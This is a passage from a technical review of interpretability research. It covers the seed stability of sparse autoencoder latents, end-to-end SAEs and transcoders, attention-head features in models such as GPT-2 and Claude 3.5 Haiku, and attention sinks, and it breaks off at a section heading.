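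The individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned nearly the same space. Each run seems to produce a different set of axes for that space. Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by using synthetic data in 32 dimensions, made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

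Features could depend on the seed because training stops too early, because it gets stuck, or because several dictionaries are equally good. With longer training, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Whatever the causes, these runs all had the same training target, so the differences between them cannot be evidence that different definitions of a feature lead to different features.

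Agreement between seeds does not prove that the latents are correct either. In SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of activations, 81 percent of latents were stable and 0.3 percent were unstable at an L0 of 62, but these SAEs explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK at an L0 of 64. A well-trained SAE with 100 latents and $k = 1$ would learn one latent per coloured shape whatever its seed, even if the model used colour and shape separately.

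Both experiments used identical data in every run, so neither measured how much the latents depend on the training text. The best evidence on this is still the difference in refusal latents between SAEs trained on chats and SAEs trained on general text. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite Cho and colleagues, who found that SAEs agreed better across seeds when trained on text generated by the language model itself. Text unfamiliar to the model may therefore be one reason SAEs differ across seeds.

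### Preserving the model's output

An ordinary SAE gets equal credit for reproducing any part of the activation vector, whether or not the model uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed this by judging the SAE on the model's predictions. They replaced the activation vector with the SAE's output, ran the remaining layers of the model, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{y}$ with the original ones $y$:

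$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The language model's weights stay frozen. Using a latent to represent a direction that does not affect the predictions increases the sparsity penalty without reducing the KL divergence. This brings the training target closer to the definition of a feature as a variable that the model uses.

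An end-to-end SAE might, however, preserve the model's predictions while changing how the later layers compute them. Braun and colleagues found signs of this, since the activations in later layers differed much more from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. They therefore trained a third type, whose loss also includes the reconstruction error at every later layer. The table compares one SAE of each type for the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen so that they degrade the predictions by roughly the same amount.

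| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about twice as many active latents as the other two. Some of these latents must describe parts of the vector that matter little for the predictions, at least on typical text. The researchers also found a direction of little functional importance that the ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully and the third type did not. Critics of SAEs had predicted this sort of structure, a feature of the activations that the model barely uses.

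Braun and colleagues also varied the seed, so their experiment can separate the effect of the target from the effect of the starting point. Two ordinary SAEs with different seeds learned similar latents, and so did two SAEs of the third type. Between the two types, however, the latents fell into two groups, those with close counterparts and those that pointed in very different directions. Differences between seeds are too small to account for the second group, so it probably reflects the change of target. The same comparison is uninformative for SAEs trained on predictions alone, because their latents differed greatly from seed to seed.

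This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the features found depend on how a feature is defined. However, it comes from a small model and from SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations, whose features vary least between seeds. With TopK SAEs, differences between seeds might be large enough to hide the effect.

End-to-end training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) tested a faster method on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. It used ordinary training for the first 95 percent of 500 million tokens, then a loss that combines reconstruction and predictions for the rest. According to its subtitle, this short finetune is all one needs. If so, much of the gain may come from adjusting an ordinary dictionary rather than finding a new one.

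### Predicting the output of an MLP layer

A transcoder's target is more local, since it covers one MLP layer's computation but nothing later. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares transcoders with SAEs that reconstruct the same layer's output. It also tests skip transcoders, which add a linear map from the layer's input to its output, so the latents only have to account for what the linear map doesn't capture.

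Researchers score a latent's interpretability by having a language model describe it from examples, then testing whether a model can use the description to recognise where the latent fires. On one such test, using Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, SAEs scored 74.6 percent, transcoders 85.4 percent and skip transcoders 86.4 percent. But when the researchers inserted the dictionaries into the model, the plain transcoder increased the prediction loss by 1.23 percent, compared with 1.10 percent for the SAE and 0.73 percent for the skip transcoder. On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53 percent and the SAE by 1.60 percent. The improvement in prediction thus depended on the skip transcoder's linear map, which belongs to no latent and which nobody has interpreted, whereas the plain transcoder's latents were more interpretable than the SAE's without such a map.

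Interpretable latents might still correspond to nothing inside the layer. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) checked this in a five-layer transformer trained on short children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active can contribute at any position. These neurons are much easier to describe than ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.61 in a normal transformer that predicts equally well (0.5 is chance). The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third MLP layer, gave both the correct numbers of total and active latents, and looked for the latent closest to each neuron's output direction. The average similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better with 4 or 16 active latents and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

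A plausible reason is that the SAE receives only the sum of eight vectors and must infer how to divide it, whereas the transcoder also receives the input that determined which eight neurons fired. But this layer has almost exactly the mathematical form of a TopK transcoder, so the test favours transcoders. In an ordinary MLP layer, by contrast, thousands of neurons may be active to some degree. Even under these ideal conditions, the average similarity only just exceeds 0.7, the threshold other researchers use for calling two latents the same.

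In ordinary models, transcoders also find neurons more reliably than anything else. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who discovered that many transcoder latents are near copies of single neurons, trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of those were near copies of neurons. With a million latents, 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of those were near copies. A dictionary about 32 times larger therefore produced little more than twice as many reproducible latents.

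They then compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's own. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how each output changes in response to a small change in each input. The similarity was about 0.3 both for the whole transcoder and for the near copies alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other latents together. So the other latents help predict the layer's output but hardly reflect how that output responds to small changes in its input.

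Many of these other latents had also not moved far during training. Their encoder directions had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, while those of the near copies had almost none. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder from neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of latents with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss faster. Two very different dictionaries can therefore meet the same target equally well, and a researcher who saw only one of them could mistake an effect of the initial weights for a property of the model.

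The remaining latents may still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in this layer respond, but each also responds to unrelated things. Some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons and respond to red alone. In transcoders that use the JumpReLU activation function, a substantial number of latents that are not copies of neurons also reappear across seeds, but Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate them. Reproducibility alone also doesn't make a neuron the right unit. An MLP layer's output is by definition a sum over its neurons, so any method trained to predict this output is pushed toward finding them. An SAE for the residual stream has no comparable fixed set of units to find.

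### What a latent responds to and what it does

Descriptions of latents are usually based on the texts that activate them. But a latent's encoder direction alone determines when it fires, while its effect on the stream depends on its decoder direction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to study the two directions separately. Comparing the encoder direction with all token embeddings lists the words that should activate the latent. Comparing the decoder direction with the matrix that produces the logits lists the words the latent should make more likely.

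A latent counted as tied to particular tokens if the top ten tokens on its list were similar in spelling and meaning and its influence was concentrated on few tokens. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of latents passed this test for the tokens they promote. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, almost no latents did, but many passed for the tokens that activate them. In the last layer, over half passed for the tokens they promote and few for the tokens that activate them. Other thresholds gave different shares but a similar pattern across layers.

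These predictions from the weights matched the running model's behavior. When Liu and Deng switched off a latent on the text that activated it most, the logit of its top word typically changed by between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparable latents without a clear group of words, the typical change was at most 0.13. Many latents therefore have effects that a list of promoted words would not reveal, such as influencing where the next layer attends.

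A single text per latent cannot show whether its effect is always the same. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, therefore switched off the same latent in many different contexts $c$ and recorded the change in all the logits each time:

$$\Delta_c = \text{logits}(\hat{x}_c - z_c\, d) - \text{logits}(\hat{x}_c)$$

Here $\hat{x}_c$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $z_c$ is the latent's activation and $d$ is its decoder direction. Both runs start from the reconstruction, so the difference excludes the error caused by replacing the original activation. If the later layers were linear, every $\Delta_c$ would be a multiple of one fixed vector. This was rarely even approximately true in three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

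The coloured shapes show how a latent with a clear description can have such variable effects. Suppose a "red" latent fires on everything red and nothing else. In a later layer, one neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{circle} - 1)$ and promotes the word "stop", and another computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$ and promotes "brick". For a red circle, the first neuron has the value 1 and the second 0, so switching off "red" lowers "stop" and doesn't affect "brick". For a red square, it lowers "brick" instead, and for a red triangle, it affects neither word. No single direction in the logits describes the effect of "red", even though the model uses it as a variable.

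Hoang and colleagues explain part of the variation by comparing latents to values and pointers in a computer program. A value is a fixed piece of information, such as the country that a city belongs to. A pointer refers to something that changes with the context. In one of their tasks, a random sequence of words is followed by "enlarged", and the model has to produce "enlarged" when the sequence recurs. A latent that helps with copying would promote "enlarged" in this text and a different word in the next. As expected, latents involved in copying and in applying made-up rules mostly had diffuse effects. Latents for countries more often had effects with a simpler structure, though these still usually spanned several directions.

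The two groups are not entirely comparable, because the researchers selected them by different methods. For the countries, they searched for latents that change the model's answer about a city, and found between 2,828 and 12,900 per SAE. For copying and rule-following, they selected latents that fired consistently when the model succeeded, and found between 4 and 78 per task. The result still matters for the choice of definition, because many latents fail if a feature has to be something that researchers can manipulate with predictable results. A latent whose effect varies can still count as a feature if a feature only has to be a variable in the model's computation, but the test then has to examine what the latent does in each context.

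### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked how much a good description proves about a latent. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with randomized weights. The randomized copies had learned nothing about language, so interpretability scores should have been much lower for them if the scores measured whether an SAE had found learned variables.

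The trained and random versions often had similar scores. For the largest model, their scores overlapped from layer to layer, although in the smallest models the random versions did worse. The researchers also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. Its scores were close to chance, so the test does not give high scores indiscriminately.

The difference between the control and the random copies suggests an explanation. In a random copy, each word still has its own vector, though an arbitrary one, and the layers may well preserve enough of it for an SAE to find latents that fire on one word or a few, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random copies did tend to be more specific to single tokens. Latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random copies. The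 researchers leave open whether random layers merely preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

A high interpretability score therefore shows that a latent fires on texts with something recognisable in common, but not that the model learned to detect this property or uses it. The latents of a random transformer are features under the definition that depends only on activations, but not under the computational definition, at least not as parts of anything the model has learned to do. The result is also not evidence that the latents of trained models are artefacts, since similar scores for trained and random transformers do not show that their latents are similar in other ways.

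Reproducibility across seeds is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though many latents still had good descriptions.

### Features that several methods find

None of these experiments compared every method on the same layer of the same model, so there is no list of features that every method finds. There was some overlap in the partial comparisons, however. In GPT-2, 879 of the 1,536 latents in the SAE of Leask and colleagues had a close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. The SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained to reconstruct the activation vector shared a group of directions with those they trained to match the model's predictions and later activations. The latents that recur across seeds are mostly the ones that fire often and matter for the reconstruction.

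Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which explained nearly as much variance as a normal SAE. During this training, however, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, so the reconstruction loss seems to reward a few directions that other runs would not find.

Agreement is most convincing when there is an independent account of what the features do. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. In three separately trained transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that closely match these neurons. When they removed the latents' contributions, accuracy on addition problems fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Removing other latents that wrote to the same part of the residual stream had no strong effect.

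## Which directions attention heads read

An attention head multiplies the residual stream by its query and key matrices, which can make perpendicular directions identical or similar directions opposite. The head therefore doesn't use the angle between two latents' directions in the stream, which is how researchers usually compare them. Methods that start from attention might find features that an SAE misses, or they might find only new relations among features the SAE already has, such as which of them a head groups together.

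### A small key matrix

Take a stream with four dimensions and a head whose keys consist of two numbers, computed with the matrix

$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $e_1$ to $e_4$ be the four coordinate directions of the stream. The directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular, so an SAE could easily give each its own latent. But both produce the key (1, 0), so the head gives them the same attention score whatever the query is. The direction $e_3$ produces the key (0, 1). The direction $e_4$ produces (0, 0), so adding any amount of it to a token leaves the key unchanged. The difference $e_1 - e_2$ also produces (0, 0), so the directions that have no effect on this head's keys span two of the stream's four dimensions.

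Another head may read the same stream with a key matrix whose rows are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). In this head, $e_1$ and $e_2$ produce opposite keys, and $e_4$ produces a nonzero key, unlike in the first head. The cosine similarity of $e_1$ and $e_2$ is thus 0 in the stream, while that of their keys is 1 in the first head and −1 in the second.

The similarity between two vectors can also change sign when a head computes their keys. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 0, 2) have a similarity of 0.6 in the stream because they share a large component along $e_4$. The first head discards this component and computes the keys (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which have a similarity of −1.

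The angle between two keys needs careful interpretation. Stretching all of a head's keys in certain directions and shrinking its queries by the same factor in those directions changes the angles between keys but leaves every attention score the same. It also doesn't change whether two keys are equal, or whether the product of a query and a key is positive or negative.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

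*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. HeadVis is an interactive tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of texts. It can also break down an attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, one on the query side and one on the key side. The latents come from an existing sparse dictionary of 10 million.

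The QK and OV circuits of a single head can respond to different things at the same token. An induction head normally finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. One such head matches rhymes instead, and in a poem it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest contribution to the attention score comes from a query latent for the sound at the end of the line and a key latent for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copies the line break, as in ordinary induction.

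A second head was already known to select the answer to multiple-choice questions. Its role turned out to be more general. In ordinary text, such as a dialogue between two speakers or a function that classifies sentiment, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. The latents differ between cases, and the query latent for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key latent for sentiment. But when the researchers multiplied the direction of the "correct answer" latent by the head's key matrix, the closest latents after this mapping were others that mark relevant content. Their directions are nearly perpendicular in the stream, like $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the key matrix brings them together. The query matrix does the same to the query latents.

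All these latents were already in the dictionary, so the discovery is a relation among them. Whether that relation is a new feature depends on the definition. If a feature is a variable that the model uses later, then the variable for this head is roughly "relevant content", and the dictionary splits it into many latents, just as latents for coloured shapes split up "red". Other parts of the model may still use these latents separately. The evidence is limited, since Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of examples and do not yet have a description of the head's behaviour precise enough to test. Angles between keys also depend partly on scaling, so a stricter test would check whether the grouped latents receive similar scores from the same queries.

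A third head attends more to items that don't match the current token than to items that do. Its attention patterns were hard to interpret until the researchers wrote sentences in which one item did not belong. From "Madrid", for example, the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. The researchers then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is not. In 98 percent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

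This behaviour is visible in the head's queries and keys. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city in short neutral phrases, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. The average between the country's query and those cities' keys is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. Scaling cannot explain the negative sign. Here too, an SAE could supply latents for both the countries and the cities, but someone who had only their directions in the stream would expect a country to attend to its own cities.

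Such a relation may not be visible in the tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. This fits the idea that the head responds to an odd one out, but it is so far below 0.87 that something else must also have contributed. Many of the head's other examples do not clearly fit the idea, and the researchers think they have found only part of what the head does.

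The fourth head has three unrelated behaviours. Earlier work had found that it helps to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. In plots of its queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours form separate clusters. Unlike a neuron, which has only one output direction, a head can write each behaviour to a different direction, so later layers can in principle tell them apart. Even for this relatively simple head, the latents gave an incomplete explanation. Based on the latents, the head appeared to handle all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

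### Directions computed from the weights

One can also look for features in the weights of the QK circuit, without training a dictionary. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_r \sigma_r\, (x_i \cdot u_r)(v_r \cdot x_j)$$

Each piece pairs a query-side direction $u_r$ with a key-side direction $v_r$ and has a strength $\sigma_r$. The query-side directions are all perpendicular to each other, as are the key-side directions. The strengths can be unevenly distributed and can differ between heads. *Attend at the Right Resolution* (2026) uses this to estimate attention scores from the strongest pieces with little computation.

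Any matrix has such a decomposition, so these singular directions need not be features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines when they are. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella added an attention head to the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues. Without the head, a model with 20 features and 10 dimensions arranged the features in ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. They then trained the head to attend whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. These two features moved to right angles with all the others, and the strongest singular directions lined up with them. In a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions, the same happened to all 40 features that mattered to the head.

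In this model, attention changed the directions of the features in the stream but not the set of features, which the experimenters had fixed in advance. An SAE would therefore be trained on different vectors if the head were absent.

Franco and colleagues also prove that the direction a head reads can differ from the direction that represents the feature. Suppose a head should respond only to the query-side feature $x_1$. If the columns of $X$ are all the query-side features, the trained head's query-side direction is proportional to $(XX^{\top})^{-1}x_1$. With only two features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, this gives (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. Its cosine similarity to $x_1$ is only 0.8, but it is perpendicular to $x_2$, so $x_2$ does not affect the score. The head's direction and the feature's direction coincide if the features are spread evenly over the whole space.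 Similarly, an SAE latent has separate encoder and decoder directions.

Nobody can check the alignment directly in a language model, because the model's true features are unknown. If the alignment holds, a few singular directions should account for a given attention score. The researchers tested this in GPT-2 and Pythia and found patterns consistent with it. A head with keys of length 128 has at most 128 pairs of singular directions, so the decomposition cannot give each latent its own pair when the head responds to thousands of them.

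In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), Cho, Yang and colleagues apply the idea to ten language models. They treat the singular directions of both the QK and the OV matrices as features and describe them automatically, as others do with SAE latents. They find that words with a specific meaning, such as "Newton", have larger components along the directions that the OV circuit reads than vaguer words such as "he". How strongly a head copies a word therefore depends partly on how much information the word carries by itself.

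Attention-causal communication uses singular directions to explain why a particular head attended to a particular token. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, introduced the method, and Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined it. It needs only one run of the model on one prompt. For a chosen head and pair of tokens, the refined method does the following:

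1. It splits the stream at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components and projects each output onto each singular direction.
2. It estimates how much each of the resulting pieces raises the attention weight, taking into account that positions compete in the softmax.
3. It removes the most important pieces one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are called signals.

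The method treats the key side the same way. Repeating the procedure for the heads that wrote the signals produces a graph of the components involved and the signals between them.

The researchers mainly tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should continue with "Mary". For Gemma-2-2B, the graphs averaged 87 components, compared with 688 for the original method. Most signals used a single singular direction. Machine-written descriptions fitted a signal's strongest examples better than random ones for 63 percent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2-2B.

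The signals also distinguish cases that look the same in a list of heads. In GPT-2 small, the same head selects the right name whichever of the two names appears first, but it uses different signals in each case. If the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the head attends to it because of this mark. If the right name comes first, the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure.

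The model uses the variable "second item of a pair", which the researchers found without an SAE, but an SAE for the same layer might also have a latent for it. The paper reports that descriptions of signals were somewhat less accurate than those of SAE latents (0.60 to 0.70 for the median signal, 0.76 for the median latent), but these scores do not show whether the signals and latents have the same directions. The method also has no principled way to choose the threshold, and it does not explain how an MLP layer came to write a signal. Single heads may also be the wrong units to analyse, which would be a deeper problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the pieces into which it decomposes attention weights usually span several heads.

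### Dictionaries trained on attention patterns

Unlike singular directions, the latents of a sparse dictionary need not be perpendicular and can outnumber a head's dimensions. One method trains two dictionaries together, one for queries and one for keys. Each takes in the residual stream before an attention layer and outputs approximate queries or keys for all the heads in that layer. The main part of the loss compares the attention patterns computed from these queries and keys with the model's own.

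Training on the patterns instead of the keys matters because much of the variation in keys has little or no effect on the patterns. Suppose three positions have scores of 6, 0 and −6. The first receives 99.75 percent of the attention, and raising the third score to −3 would still give the third position less than 0.02 percent. A dictionary that had to reproduce the keys would use latents to represent this difference.

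The two dictionaries do not yet show which query latents interact with which key latents. For each head, the weights give a table $M$ with an entry for every pair. A second round of training learns a mask $m$ that removes as many entries as possible while preserving the patterns. The score (leaving out bias terms) is then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} z^Q_a(x_i)\; m_{ab} M_{ab}\; z^K_b(x_j)$$

where $z^Q_a$ and $z^K_b$ are the activations of query latent $a$ and key latent $b$.

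Researchers tried this on three layers of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 2,400 latents, of which 14 to 20 were active at a time. Inserting the reconstructed patterns into the model preserved almost all of its performance, but this is a lenient test because even removing the patterns does less damage than removing other components. The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of the about 69 million possible entries in a layer's tables. In a brief comparison, dictionaries trained to reproduce the queries and keys themselves needed about 16,000 latents to achieve similar patterns.

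Some of the surviving pairs make sense. In a head known for copying names, a key latent for names interacts with one query latent for prepositions and conjunctions and with another for titles that a name should follow. The head thus has at least two reasons to attend to names, which its attention pattern alone would not show. But many other latents were opaque, and 80 to 95 percent of all latents died during training. This could mean that attention uses only a small part of the information in the stream, or that the training was poor. The surviving latents may be new features or a selection of those an SAE would find. Deciding which would require matching the two sets of directions. The size of the tables also becomes a problem for larger models. With 16,000 latents in each dictionary, the tables for the same layer would have about 3 billion entries.

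In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried a stricter design, QK diagonalisation, that needs no such table. Separate encoders turn a head's queries and keys into latents, and each query latent can interact with only one key latent. The model adds up the contributions of all pairs and applies the softmax. Training minimises the squared error between the result and the original attention pattern, with penalties that keep the activations sparse.

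In the simplest version, each query latent and each key latent is a single number, so every pair has rank one. The researchers wanted a version of this kind that matched the attention patterns with a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, using far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions, but they could not find one. In almost every set-up, roughly a thousand pairs involved in induction accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more pairs did not improve it. When the researchers trained on several heads at once, the other pairs often cancelled each other out.

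This result is compatible with the more successful one with the mask. The models and measures of success were different, and the mask lets a query latent interact with many key latents. If two query latents respond to the same three key latents in different proportions, a strictly paired dictionary may need several copies of each, which raises the number of active latents. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the rank-one restriction is the problem and have moved on to pairs with several numbers on each side. They describe all this work as preliminary, so weaknesses in the training could also explain the result.

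The induction pairs are more specific than the usual description of induction heads suggests. Some match surnames, some match syllables in words that begin with C or K, and others match words for directions. An ordinary SAE may well have latents for surnames, but the pairs also show that a surname at one position makes the head attend to a position connected with an earlier surname.

### Looking for a chosen feature

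Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, take the opposite approach and start with a feature that they already suspect a head of using. For each query $q$ they collect two keys, $k^+$, which matches the query in this feature, and $k^-$, which does not. Everything else should be the same. They then compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big]$$

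Suppose the first number in every query and key encodes colour and the second encodes shape, each as 1 or −1. If the chosen feature is colour, the product of the first numbers is 1 for matching keys and −1 for the others, so the top left entry of $\Delta C$ is 2. The other products have the same average in both groups, so the other entries are 0. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the number of dimensions colour occupies, here one, and its direction in the queries and in the keys.

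The researchers trained small heads on artificial data for which they knew the correct answer. The method recovered the dimensions of two variables when the head had room for both. Otherwise, the head stored the variables in overlapping directions and the method miscounted their dimensions.

In Llama 3.1-8B, they applied it to heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each took up one dimension. Swapping two keys' components in this five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from one item to the other, for example from a fruit to an animal. Swapping their components in a random five-dimensional space moved far less. They also studied prompts in which nine objects are in nine boxes and the model must name the box that holds one of them. Some heads find the box using both the object's place in the order (two or three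 dimensions) and its identity (nine or ten dimensions). Swapping both components moved most of the attention to another box.

Even so, part of the attention scores remained unexplained. The method can show where in a head a feature lies and how many dimensions it takes up, but it cannot find a feature that nobody thought to look for. It also does not establish that the model itself uses the chosen feature as a single unit. In the artificial data, the researchers defined a variable with several independent coordinates as one feature, but heads with enough capacity split it into those coordinates.

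### Rules for existing latents

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) take SAE features as given and look only for relations among them. They use existing SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and train another SAE on the output of every attention head. They aim to explain each output latent with rules stated only in terms of input latents.

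Two numbers computed from the weights determine a skip-gram rule. The first is the attention score that a query latent and a key latent produce together, and the second is how strongly the key latent activates an output latent after passing through the value matrix. If both are high, the output latent should fire when the query latent follows the key latent at some distance. For example, a latent in the first layer fires on "then" if "If" came earlier.

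Most output latents could be described well with about 100 such rules, although the descriptions were worse for later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate texts where a latent fires most strongly from texts where it does not fire at all.

The researchers also found rules about absence, which someone looking only at a latent's strongest examples would probably miss. One latent fires on "com" at the end of web addresses, after the characters "://", but fires less if "twitter" appears in the text. This happens because positions compete for attention in the softmax. If "://" has a score of 2 and the only other position has a score of 0, "://" receives 88 percent of the attention. If "twitter" then appears with a score of 4, the share of "://" falls to 12 percent. To confirm the effect in the first layer, the researchers inserted such distracting words before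 texts that activate a latent, and its average activation fell further with each copy. Even in the first layer, over a quarter of latents followed rules about absence. A few latents followed counting rules, including one that fires more strongly the more often "games" has appeared.

These rules reveal interactions that the list of latents does not contain, but any mistakes in the list carry over to the rules. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that SAE latents may not be the best units for describing attention, and suggest learning the input latents together with the rules to make the rules shorter. They also assume that the latent that attracts attention is the one whose content the head moves, which is not true of the head that matches rhymes but copies line breaks.

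### Position and attention sinks

Some directions in the stream, such as those that encode position, may matter mainly because they influence where heads attend. We might expect an SAE to represent position badly, since every token has one and the sparsity penalty discourages latents that are always active.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some SAE latents track a token's distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. The paper studied latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are most common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. Many frequently active latents come in pairs with opposite directions. A latent cannot have a negative activation, so the SAE needs two latents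 to cover one axis, and both correspond to a single feature of the model.

To test whether these latents were an accident of training, the researchers removed the directions they span from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE. It learned almost no frequently active latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The experiment shows that the latents reflect something in the stream, but not that attention heads use it, since position also helps predict the next token, for instance when a sentence is about to end.

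Attention sinks are a second candidate. Because attention weights add up to one, a head with nothing useful to move must still attend to something. Many heads then attend to the first token, often a special marker that opens the text. The pair of dictionaries with a learned mask may have found a signal for this. One query latent fired on a large share of tokens with no recognisable theme, but one of its strongest partners on the key side fired only on the opening marker. Judging by this pairing, the query latent probably makes heads attend to the marker, which in effect switches them off. The texts that activated the latent were not enough to work this out.

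It is less clear whether ordinary SAEs contain this signal. Sun and colleagues found frequently active latents whose directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. One pair influences how certain the model is about its next token. Others have no such effect, and the researchers speculate that these might carry the signal for attention sinks, but did not test this. An SAE could also represent part of the signal without any latent, because the decoder bias can represent a component that is identical on every token. On the key side, an SAE that never sees the first token during training has no reason to learn a latent for it.

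A different attention mechanism could remove the need for a sink. One possibility is to add 1 to the sum in the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

If a head has scores of −5 for all three available positions, the ordinary softmax gives each a third of the attention, but a softmax with 1 added to the denominator gives them only 2 percent in total. A head could then contribute almost nothing without attending to the first token, so it would no longer need a direction that marks this token for attention. A query-side signal might remain, because something in the stream would still have to make the scores low when the head has nothing to move. The model would also still need to represent position.

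## What is lost when attention patterns are held fixed

To explain how a model reached an answer, researchers need to know what its features are and how they influence each other. One common tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of which latents raised or lowered which others on a single prompt. Most attribution graphs trace what attention heads move between tokens but leave out why the heads attended to those tokens.

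### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

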